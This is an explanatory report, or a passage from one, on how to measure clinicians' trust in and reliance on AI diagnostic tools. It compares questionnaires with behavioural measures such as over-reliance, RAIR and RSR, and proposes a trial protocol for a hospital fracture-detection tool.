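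A high score therefore identified dermatologists who changed their minds more readily, but not those who knew when to do so. Whether a hospital should want more such dermatologists depends on how often the tool is right and how much harm each kind of error does. In this study, the AI's advice led dermatologists to correct 139 wrong answers and give up 82 right ones, a net gain of 57. If greater trust had doubled both numbers, the net gain would have been 114, but dermatologists would have given up another 82 correct diagnoses, possibly including melanomas they had recognised without help.

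### Equal trust can hide different errors

A concept bottleneck model is an AI that looks for features a person can recognise, called concepts, and then bases its verdict on them. For an email, a concept might be whether the sender puts the reader under time pressure. Bogani and colleagues gave one group no AI, one group only the verdict, one group the verdict with the concepts, and one group concepts they could also correct. The AI was right about eight of each person's ten items.

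Average scores on the Hoffman scale did not differ significantly between the three groups with AI support, whether they judged emails (p = 0.19) or birds (p = 0.08). Overall accuracy with the emails didn't differ significantly either, at 81% to 83%. But on the emails that the AI got wrong, people who saw only the verdict were right 55% of the time, compared with 68% for people who also saw the concepts. Comparing the designs by trust score would have given no reason to show users the concepts.

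This result is only suggestive, because the 13-point difference barely reached significance (p = 0.047), each person saw just two wrong verdicts, and the experiment with birds showed no significant difference of this kind.

The researchers also changed the Hoffman scale. They reversed the items on predictability, speed and liking, so that one became "I do not like using the system for decision making", and they used seven answer options instead of five. The changes guard against respondents' tendency to agree with statements, but they make the results hard to compare with those from the video experiment by Scharowski and colleagues.

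About a third of the people who could correct the concepts never did so. Those who did rated the AI lower than the verdict-only group did on one item, whether it performs better than a novice. The median was 3.5 against 4 with emails, and 4 against 5 with birds. This suggests a difference that the average score didn't show. The people who made corrections may have noticed mistakes in the concepts, or people who like to check a machine's work may think less of machines to begin with.

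The drone experiment shows more clearly that people with the same trust score can behave in opposite ways. Jackson and colleagues compared a warning system that tended to miss collisions with one that tended to raise false alarms, and made both kinds of error equally noticeable. Trust fell by a similar amount with either system, but people acted on warnings more often with the system prone to misses and accepted silence as an all-clear more often with the one prone to false alarms.

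Yamani (2025), one of the researchers, adds in the slides *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* that the Jian and Chancey scales gave the same pattern. Trust partly accounted for the effect of errors on whether people acted on a warning, but not on whether they accepted the absence of one. In the alarm study by Wiczorek and Meyer, trust was related to accepting the absence of an alarm but not to acting on one. The behaviour that a trust score predicts may therefore depend on the task.

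A hospital could have the same problem with two fracture tools, one that misses breaks and one that flags healthy bones. Clinicians might give both a trust score of 3, yet look harder at X-rays the first tool had passed and pay less attention to the second tool's flags. Some of those ignored flags could be real fractures, and the hospital could not detect that risk from the score.

### Why high stakes are harder to test

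A good tool makes few errors, so studying how people handle them takes many cases. To see two errors, a clinician has to read an average of 25 X-rays if the fracture tool is wrong on 8% of them, and 200 if it is wrong on 1%. Researchers usually add errors to solve this, as they did in the four experiments. Yamani describes rates of around 30% in the laboratory's earlier experiments as unrealistically high. People who see an error every few minutes have good reason to stay alert, so these experiments may underestimate how often clinicians would follow wrong advice from a tool that had been right for weeks.

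In a trial with a natural error rate, some clinicians may never see the tool fail. If it errs on 8% of X-rays, the chance that a clinician sees no errors in 20 X-rays is 0.92²⁰, or about 19%. In a group of 20 clinicians, about four would rate their trust without having seen an error. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes cases in which trust fell sharply after people saw errors, even though the system was still performing within expected bounds. A score from a short trial may therefore depend partly on which clinicians happened to see an error.

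*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to imitate a reliable tool, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
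| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Expertise only partly protected the radiologists, but it does make a difference. Küper and colleagues found that more experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less and that wrong advice misled them less often. Results from students or members of the public may therefore not apply to a hospital's specialists.

Experts may also trust a tool and still check its output. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), senior clinicians rated their trust at 5.37 out of 7 and junior ones at 4.94, but the seniors checked the tool's output considerably more. With nine seniors and seven juniors, the difference in trust could easily be due to chance. Still, a high trust score doesn't necessarily mean that someone has stopped checking.

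Participants in these experiments were also not accountable to anyone for their mistakes. Choudhury and colleagues took away ten points for a wrong decision, and Bogani and colleagues offered £5 to the most accurate people in each group. Other researchers have asked people to pick edible mushrooms on a screen with an AI's help, which makes the imagined danger greater but puts nobody in real danger. In a hospital, a missed fracture harms a patient and may lead to a complaint or a lawsuit. *From resistance to reliance* lists liability and accountability among the concerns that AI raises in radiology. It also lists deskilling, the gradual loss of skills that people stop practising, which a half-hour experiment cannot measure.

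Short trials may not give users time to learn how reliable a tool is. In a study by Ranes and colleagues, Army aviators used automation about equally often whether it was 70% or 90% reliable. Each simulation lasted only about five minutes, which may have been too short for them to notice the difference.

### What can a trial with 20 clinicians establish?

Specialists are scarce and busy, so studies of medical tools are often small. Suppose the hospital runs a trial in which 20 clinicians each read a set of X-rays with the tool's recommendations, two of which are wrong, and then fill in a seven-point trust scale.

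The study of senior and junior clinicians provides realistic figures for trust. Its 16 participants had an average of 5.18 and a standard deviation of 0.78. With the same figures and 20 clinicians, the margin of error for a 95% confidence interval is

2.09 × 0.78 / √20 = 0.37

where 2.09 is the multiplier for a sample of this size. The interval runs from 4.81 to 5.55, which is precise enough for most purposes.

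The 20 clinicians also make 40 decisions about wrong advice. If they follow it in 14 of them, the rate is 35%, and the margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / 40) = 0.15

The interval therefore runs from 20%, where clinicians catch four out of five of the tool's errors, to 50%, where they catch only half.

This interval is still slightly too narrow because it treats the 40 decisions as independent. If each clinician's two decisions correlate at 0.20, they contain less information than decisions by two different people. The usual correction divides 40 by 1.2, which leaves the equivalent of 33 independent decisions and widens the interval to 19% to 51%. The wider interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of clinicians, not the choice of recommendations. If everyone sees the same two wrong recommendations and both happen to be easy to spot, recruiting another hundred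 clinicians would not remove the bias.

Even if nobody followed any of the 40 wrong recommendations, the true rate of following such recommendations could still be as high as about 7%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval.

Comparing two versions of the tool takes many more decisions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 35% to 20% in how often clinicians follow wrong advice, the hospital would need about 135 decisions with wrong advice per version, or 68 clinicians making two each, before any correction for correlated answers. About 40 clinicians per version would be enough to detect a half-point difference in trust. A trial can therefore be large enough to compare trust scores but too small to compare how often clinicians follow wrong advice.

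A recent experiment shows that these numbers are realistic. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, first alone and then with an answer from a language model that cited medical texts. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physician was right at first and the model was wrong in only 48 of the 736 decisions. Physicians gave up their right answer in 17 of these, or 35% (confidence interval about 22% to 49%).

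The physicians did not fill in a trust questionnaire, but they judged whether each cited text supported the model's answer. These judgments were closely related to what they did next:

| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted the model's right answer after being wrong | Kept their own right answer when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
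| None supported the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The samples in the last column are tiny, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the citations may not have caused the difference. But the difference is large, and a trust score at the end of the session would have missed it, because each physician saw answers with and without convincing citations.

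### Reluctance that questionnaires revealed

If clinicians can choose whether to use a tool, low trust may keep them from opening it at all, and records of how they handle its advice can't show why. Questionnaires have been more useful here. In *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), two specialists rated their trust in an AI's reading of X-rays together with its explanations. Trust was low, and the researchers judged the system unsuitable for real-world use until trust improved. Two people are enough to uncover a problem worth investigating, but too few to estimate how many of their colleagues would share it.

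Several questionnaires for clinicians focus on adoption. TrAAIT, short for Trust and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Technology, has 20 items and takes about five minutes. It links clinicians' trust in an application to how credible its information is, how reliable it is and how valuable they find it, and is meant to help organisations find out what keeps clinicians from using AI. *Acceptance and Readiness for AI Among United Arab Emirates–Based Health Care Practitioners* combined the theory behind TrAAIT with two older models of why people adopt technology, and surveyed 182 practitioners. Such surveys measure acceptance through respondents' ratings rather than records of use.

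*Modeling the influence of attitudes, trust, and beliefs on endoscopists' acceptance* found that doctors' trust in how well particular AI applications worked directly predicted whether they accepted them, but their general attitudes to AI did not. A hospital that asked its radiologists how they felt about AI in general might therefore learn little about whether they would use its fracture tool.

Trust also depends on which patients clinicians have in mind. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* asked 57 clinicians in acute care about four groups of patients. For stable patients on a ward, 75% said they trusted AI somewhat or strongly. The figure was 47% for ward patients who were getting worse, and 44% both for emergency patients without a clear diagnosis and for critically ill patients in intensive care. The same clinicians answered for all four groups,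 so differences between departments' staff can't explain the drop. A hospital with results like these could introduce a tool on its general wards first and find out what intensive care staff would need to see before they used it.

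## What should be measured alongside trust?

Suppose the fracture tool gives a yes-or-no reading of 20 X-rays and gets 16 right. Two clinicians, Ana and Ben, each follow it on 16 X-rays and later rate their trust in it at 4 out of 5. Ana rejects the four wrong readings. Ben follows those four and rejects four correct readings.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating | 4 | 4 |
| Readings followed | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
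| Right readings followed | 16 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Wrong readings followed | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Right diagnoses | 20 | 12 |

Ben would have scored 16 if he had accepted every reading. A hospital that recorded only trust ratings and how often users agreed with the tool couldn't distinguish him from Ana.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, use a similar example and split each user's decisions into right and wrong advice followed and right and wrong advice overridden. For yes-or-no decisions, it follows that

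final score − AI's score = wrong advice overridden − right advice overridden

This gives +4 for Ana and −4 for Ben. A clinician who rejected four readings at random would, on average, reject 3.2 right ones and 0.8 wrong ones, and score 13.6. A clinician who overrides the tool improves on the tool's own score only if more than half of the rejected readings are wrong.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance rates

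The simplest measures that separate Ana from Ben are two rates:

over-reliance rate = wrong advice followed / all wrong advice

under-reliance rate = right advice rejected / all right advice

Ana's rates are both zero, while Ben's are 100% and 25%. Researchers need to report both rates because a person can bring under-reliance to zero by accepting everything, or over-reliance to zero by rejecting everything.

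Some studies merge the two into one percentage of appropriate decisions. This can be misleading, since the percentage can rise just because people have become less critical. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised this percentage by 2.1 or 3.8 points, depending on how the AI presented the advice. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often without explanations (40.0%) as with them (37.7%), and the researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. With a tool that is right 80% of the time, each extra reading that a clinician follows instead of overriding, without looking at the X-ray, adds 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 right diagnoses on average.

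The two rates also don't show what a person would have decided alone. If Ben had already misdiagnosed the four X-rays that the tool got wrong, the tool only confirmed his mistakes. If he had diagnosed them correctly, it led him to abandon four correct diagnoses, which is a more serious finding about the tool.

### Measures that use a first answer

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people for an answer before they see the AI's advice, and count only cases where the two differ in correctness. They define two measures:

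relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to right advice / cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept / cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Suppose a third clinician, Carla, diagnoses the same 20 X-rays before and after seeing the tool's readings:

| Carla's first answer | Tool's reading | X-rays | What she does |
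|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 11 | Keeps her answer |
| Wrong | Right | 5 | Switches on 3 |
| Right | Wrong | 3 | Keeps her answer on 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 | Keeps her answer |

Her RAIR is 3/5, or 60%, and her RSR is 2/3, or 67%. She ends with 16 correct diagnoses (11 + 3 + 2), two more than she had alone and the same number as the tool.

If people never change an answer that the AI agrees with, they beat the AI when

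RSR × (right first answers with wrong advice) > (1 − RAIR) × (wrong first answers with right advice)

For Carla, both sides equal 2. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when the final result beats both the person alone and the AI alone, so Carla's doesn't qualify. This standard is strict. A hospital would probably still be glad of the two extra diagnoses, and hardly anyone using a nearly perfect tool could meet the standard.

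In one experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half of the AI's advice was wrong. One group saw only the advice, and another also saw which words had influenced it.

| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

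The highlighting made people more willing to correct their mistakes, though this gain was only just significant (p = 0.05), and the trust scores did not reflect it. Trust was still related to behaviour, as people with higher trust had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, much like the dermatologists Küper and colleagues tested.

A design can also improve one measure while worsening the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations based on features of the case. They also lowered RSR compared with no explanation, by somewhere between 1 and 25 percentage points. Averaging the two measures could have hidden this trade-off.

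RAIR and RSR often depend on very few cases. Carla's RSR, for example, depends on three X-rays. RSR can't be calculated for a clinician who never receives wrong advice after a right first answer. Asking for a first answer also changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people may stick with an answer they have already given, which could explain the low RAIR in their experiment. Schoeffer and colleagues add that many real decisions include no independent first answer, because the AI's advice is on the screen from the start.

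### Following too often, or following the wrong cases

A clinician can lose accuracy by following a tool too often or too rarely, or by following it on the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these losses. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which a person chooses the AI's answer, and compare four scores:

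- The baseline is the better of the AI alone and the person alone. For Carla, it is the tool's 16.
- The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who always picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. If she knew the outcomes, she would score 19, because Carla and the tool are both wrong on only one X-ray.
- The constrained benchmark is the best possible score at the person's own reliance level. Carla follows the tool in four of eight disagreements, and the best choice of four would give 18.
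- The actual score is 16.

The researchers divide each loss by the most that the person and the AI could gain by working together, here 19 − 16 = 3:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) / possible gain = (19 − 18) / 3 = 0.33

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) / possible gain = (18 − 16) / 3 = 0.67

Two-thirds of Carla's loss therefore comes from choosing the wrong cases. Telling her to follow the tool more often would help her less than teaching her to recognise the X-rays it tends to misread.

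The framework also considers whether a decision was sensible given the odds, not just how it turned out. If a tool has a 92% chance of being right about an X-ray and a clinician has a 60% chance, following the tool is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong, but the over-reliance rate counts that decision as a failure. The scores can reflect how serious each error is, so a hospital could give a missed fracture five times the weight of an unnecessary scan.

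Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. People relied on the AI more than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly, although Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations hadn't helped because they increased over-reliance. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions. In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their answers. It makes little sense in such a case to test whether people and an AI do better together.

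The benchmark is hard to calculate because nobody at the hospital knows the true probability that the tool is right about a particular X-ray. Using the known outcomes, as in Carla's example, gives the ideal decision-maker the benefit of hindsight and makes discrimination loss look larger than it is. Guo and colleagues treat that figure as an upper limit and get a lower one by grouping similar cases. They report that both led to the same conclusions. The method also assumes that people choose between their own answer and the AI's, so it doesn't suit estimates such as a drug dose, where a clinician might settle on a number in between.

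### When nobody knows the right answer

All these measures require knowing the right answer. A hospital can confirm a fracture with a CT scan or a later X-ray, but it can't confirm which of two reasonable treatments a patient should have had.

Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose testing how stable a language model's recommendation is. They ask the model the same question repeatedly, reorder or reword the options, add detail to the situation, and then move to related situations. A recommendation gets a higher grade the more of these changes it survives. For six of the seven models they tested, independent people agreed significantly more about the recommendations with higher grades.

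A stable recommendation can still be wrong, as when a tool consistently misses hairline fractures. The grade also describes the advice rather than the user, so researchers could combine it with records of decisions to check whether people follow stable recommendations more often than unstable ones. If they do, that would at least be evidence that they can tell the two apart.

### One name for several measures

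Researchers haven't agreed on which of these measures to use. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, by Raees and Papangelis, reviews 22 experiments published between 2020 and 2025 and identifies three views of appropriate reliance. Ten studies take the traditional view and compare only the advice with the final decision. Ten use the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. Two take a "dominance" view and judge reliance by whether the AI's influence left the person better or worse off.

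| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Schemmer and colleagues | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
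| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

A clinician who corrects her mistake thanks to the tool shows "appropriate reliance" on one view and "beneficial over-reliance" on another. The over-reliance rate also depends on which cases are counted. Carla followed two of the tool's four wrong readings, so her traditional rate is 50%. The rate is one in three, or 33%, if we count only the cases where her first answer was right. The formula in the review's appendix divides by all cases where she and the tool initially disagreed, which gives one in eight, or 12.5%. To compare published over-reliance rates, a hospital needs to know what each study divided by.

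Twenty of the 22 studies in the review tested novices rather than experts, mostly recruiting them online, and seven used a simulated AI. Thirteen measured over-reliance but only eight measured under-reliance, although a clinician who rejects a correct AI reading can also harm a patient. Few studies followed people long enough to measure how their reliance changed.

### Experiments with nothing at stake

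Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021) reviewed 83 papers in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* and found problems with how researchers set up trust experiments. Only 22 of the papers defined trust. Twelve studies included nothing that could make participants feel vulnerable. Only 20 of the 65 quantitative studies had real consequences for a wrong decision, such as losing money or having to wait. Most used imagined consequences, such as a virtual car crash. Participants in one simulated emergency evacuation rated its credibility at 1.5 out of 7.

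According to Vereschak and colleagues, a study measures confidence rather than trust if its participants are not vulnerable to a bad outcome. A participant may be quite sure that an AI is right about an archived X-ray and still hesitate to act on the same reading when a patient could be paralysed. The objection also applies to behavioural measures, since people who have nothing to lose may check the AI's output less carefully.

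The review offers 16 guidelines. It recommends that researchers define trust, choose an established questionnaire that covers vulnerability and positive expectations, and report statistics on how well it worked. Studies should also involve real consequences, have participants use the system for longer, and record their expertise and self-confidence. The reviewers recommend making sure participants begin with positive expectations, because trust can't develop without them, but warn that this could bias a study meant to evaluate a particular system. A hospital should therefore tell its clinicians the tool's tested accuracy rather than introduce it as "highly reliable".

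### Behaviour or attitude?

Raees and Papangelis argue that questionnaires capture only people's perceptions and can't establish whether people rely on an AI appropriately. This argument is strong where safety is concerned, because a patient with a missed fracture is harmed by the clinician's decision, whatever the clinician's attitude toward the AI.

Vereschak and colleagues object to the opposite mistake of treating behaviour as a measure of trust. A patient with no other option, for instance, may follow a doctor's advice without trusting it. Vereschak and colleagues recommend calling records of such decisions "trust-related behavioral measures" to avoid confusion. Lai and Tan, by contrast, measured trust by how often people accepted the AI's advice, and by that standard Ana and Ben both have a trust score of 80%.

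In their review, Vereschak and colleagues found no study that had established a link between trust and bodily signals such as heart rate or sweating. Some researchers have hoped to use these signals to measure trust without relying on people's own reports.

The two positions are compatible because they concern different questions. A hospital that wants to know whether clinicians catch the tool's errors has to look at their decisions, and no questionnaire can replace that. If it wants to know why they miss errors, or what they might do once a rule requiring them to use the tool ends, it can't learn this from their decisions alone. A safety test should give priority to the decisions and use the questionnaire to help interpret them.

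### A protocol for the fracture tool

The hospital could test the tool with 20 clinicians as follows. The numbers are only illustrative, but the order matters.

| Stage | What clinicians do | What the hospital learns |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use | Read the tool's tested accuracy; answer questions on propensity to trust and on confidence in their own readings | Their starting point |
| Practice | Read 15 X-rays with the tool and see the right answers; then fill in a full trust questionnaire | Trust before the decisions it is supposed to predict |
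| Test | Read 60 X-rays, 12 of them with wrong readings from the tool; answer one trust question after every 15 | Over-reliance, under-reliance, RAIR and RSR, and changes in trust |
| End of test | Fill in the full questionnaire again and explain some of their decisions in a short interview | Overall change in trust, and the reasons for it |
| First months in use | Use the tool on the ward; answer one trust question a month | Whether habits change |

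The hospital should set its limits before anyone sees the results, such as the highest acceptable share of the tool's missed fractures that clinicians also miss. The 12 wrong readings should be real mistakes by the tool, six missed fractures and six false alarms. The hospital should report the two kinds separately and vary which X-rays each clinician sees, so that the result doesn't depend on a few easy or difficult images.

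On half of the X-rays, clinicians would commit to a diagnosis before seeing the tool's reading, so that researchers could calculate RAIR and RSR. On the other half, they would see the reading immediately, as they will on the ward. If they follow many more wrong readings in the second format, diagnosing first was helping them reject them. There is some evidence for this effect. In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again, people who made their own prediction first had less reliance loss but slightly more discrimination loss.

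No trial should put patients at risk to create vulnerability. Small payments may not matter much to a specialist, but clinicians could be made accountable by agreeing to discuss their errors with colleagues afterwards. During the test, the hospital should not reveal the right answer after each X-ray. Most of the quantitative experiments that Vereschak and colleagues reviewed gave immediate feedback, but clinicians on a ward may learn of a mistake weeks later or never.

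If 20 clinicians each see 12 wrong readings, they make 240 decisions about wrong advice. If decisions by the same clinician correlate at 0.20, the 240 decisions provide about as much information as 75 independent ones. With an over-reliance rate of 35%, the 95% confidence interval would then run from about 24% to 46%.

The tool is wrong on 20% of X-rays in the test but only 8% on the ward, so the hospital has to adjust the overall result:

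expected accuracy = share of right readings × (1 − under-reliance rate) + share of wrong readings × (1 − over-reliance rate)

Suppose clinicians reject 10% of the tool's correct readings and follow 35% of its wrong ones. In the test, where the tool is right 80% of the time, they score 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.65 = 85%, which is better than the tool alone. On the ward, where the tool is right 92% of the time, the same behaviour gives 0.92 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.65 = 88%, which is worse than the tool alone. The 88% may be optimistic, because people who rarely see an error tend to become less alert.

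Clinicians complete the full questionnaire after practice, so that they have some experience of the tool, and before the test, so that their decisions can't influence their answers. The hospital should keep the published wording and, if it uses the Jian scale, report trust and distrust separately.

The questionnaire helps the hospital choose a remedy. If clinicians follow many wrong readings and report high trust, showing them examples of the tool's mistakes is a reasonable first step. If they follow just as many but report low trust, that training would probably achieve little, and the hospital should look at workload, time pressure and its own rules. If they rarely open the tool, their answers can help show whether they doubt its readings or simply find it slow. The hospital can then check these explanations in the interviews.

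Once the tool is in use, the hospital can record how often clinicians open it, how long they look at the X-ray before accepting a reading, and how often they override it. These records don't show which fractures both the clinician and the tool missed. Such fractures may never be found, because usually nobody orders another scan when both agree that nothing is broken. The hospital should have a second radiologist recheck a random sample of those X-rays. It should also repeat the test with new images after every major update to the tool.
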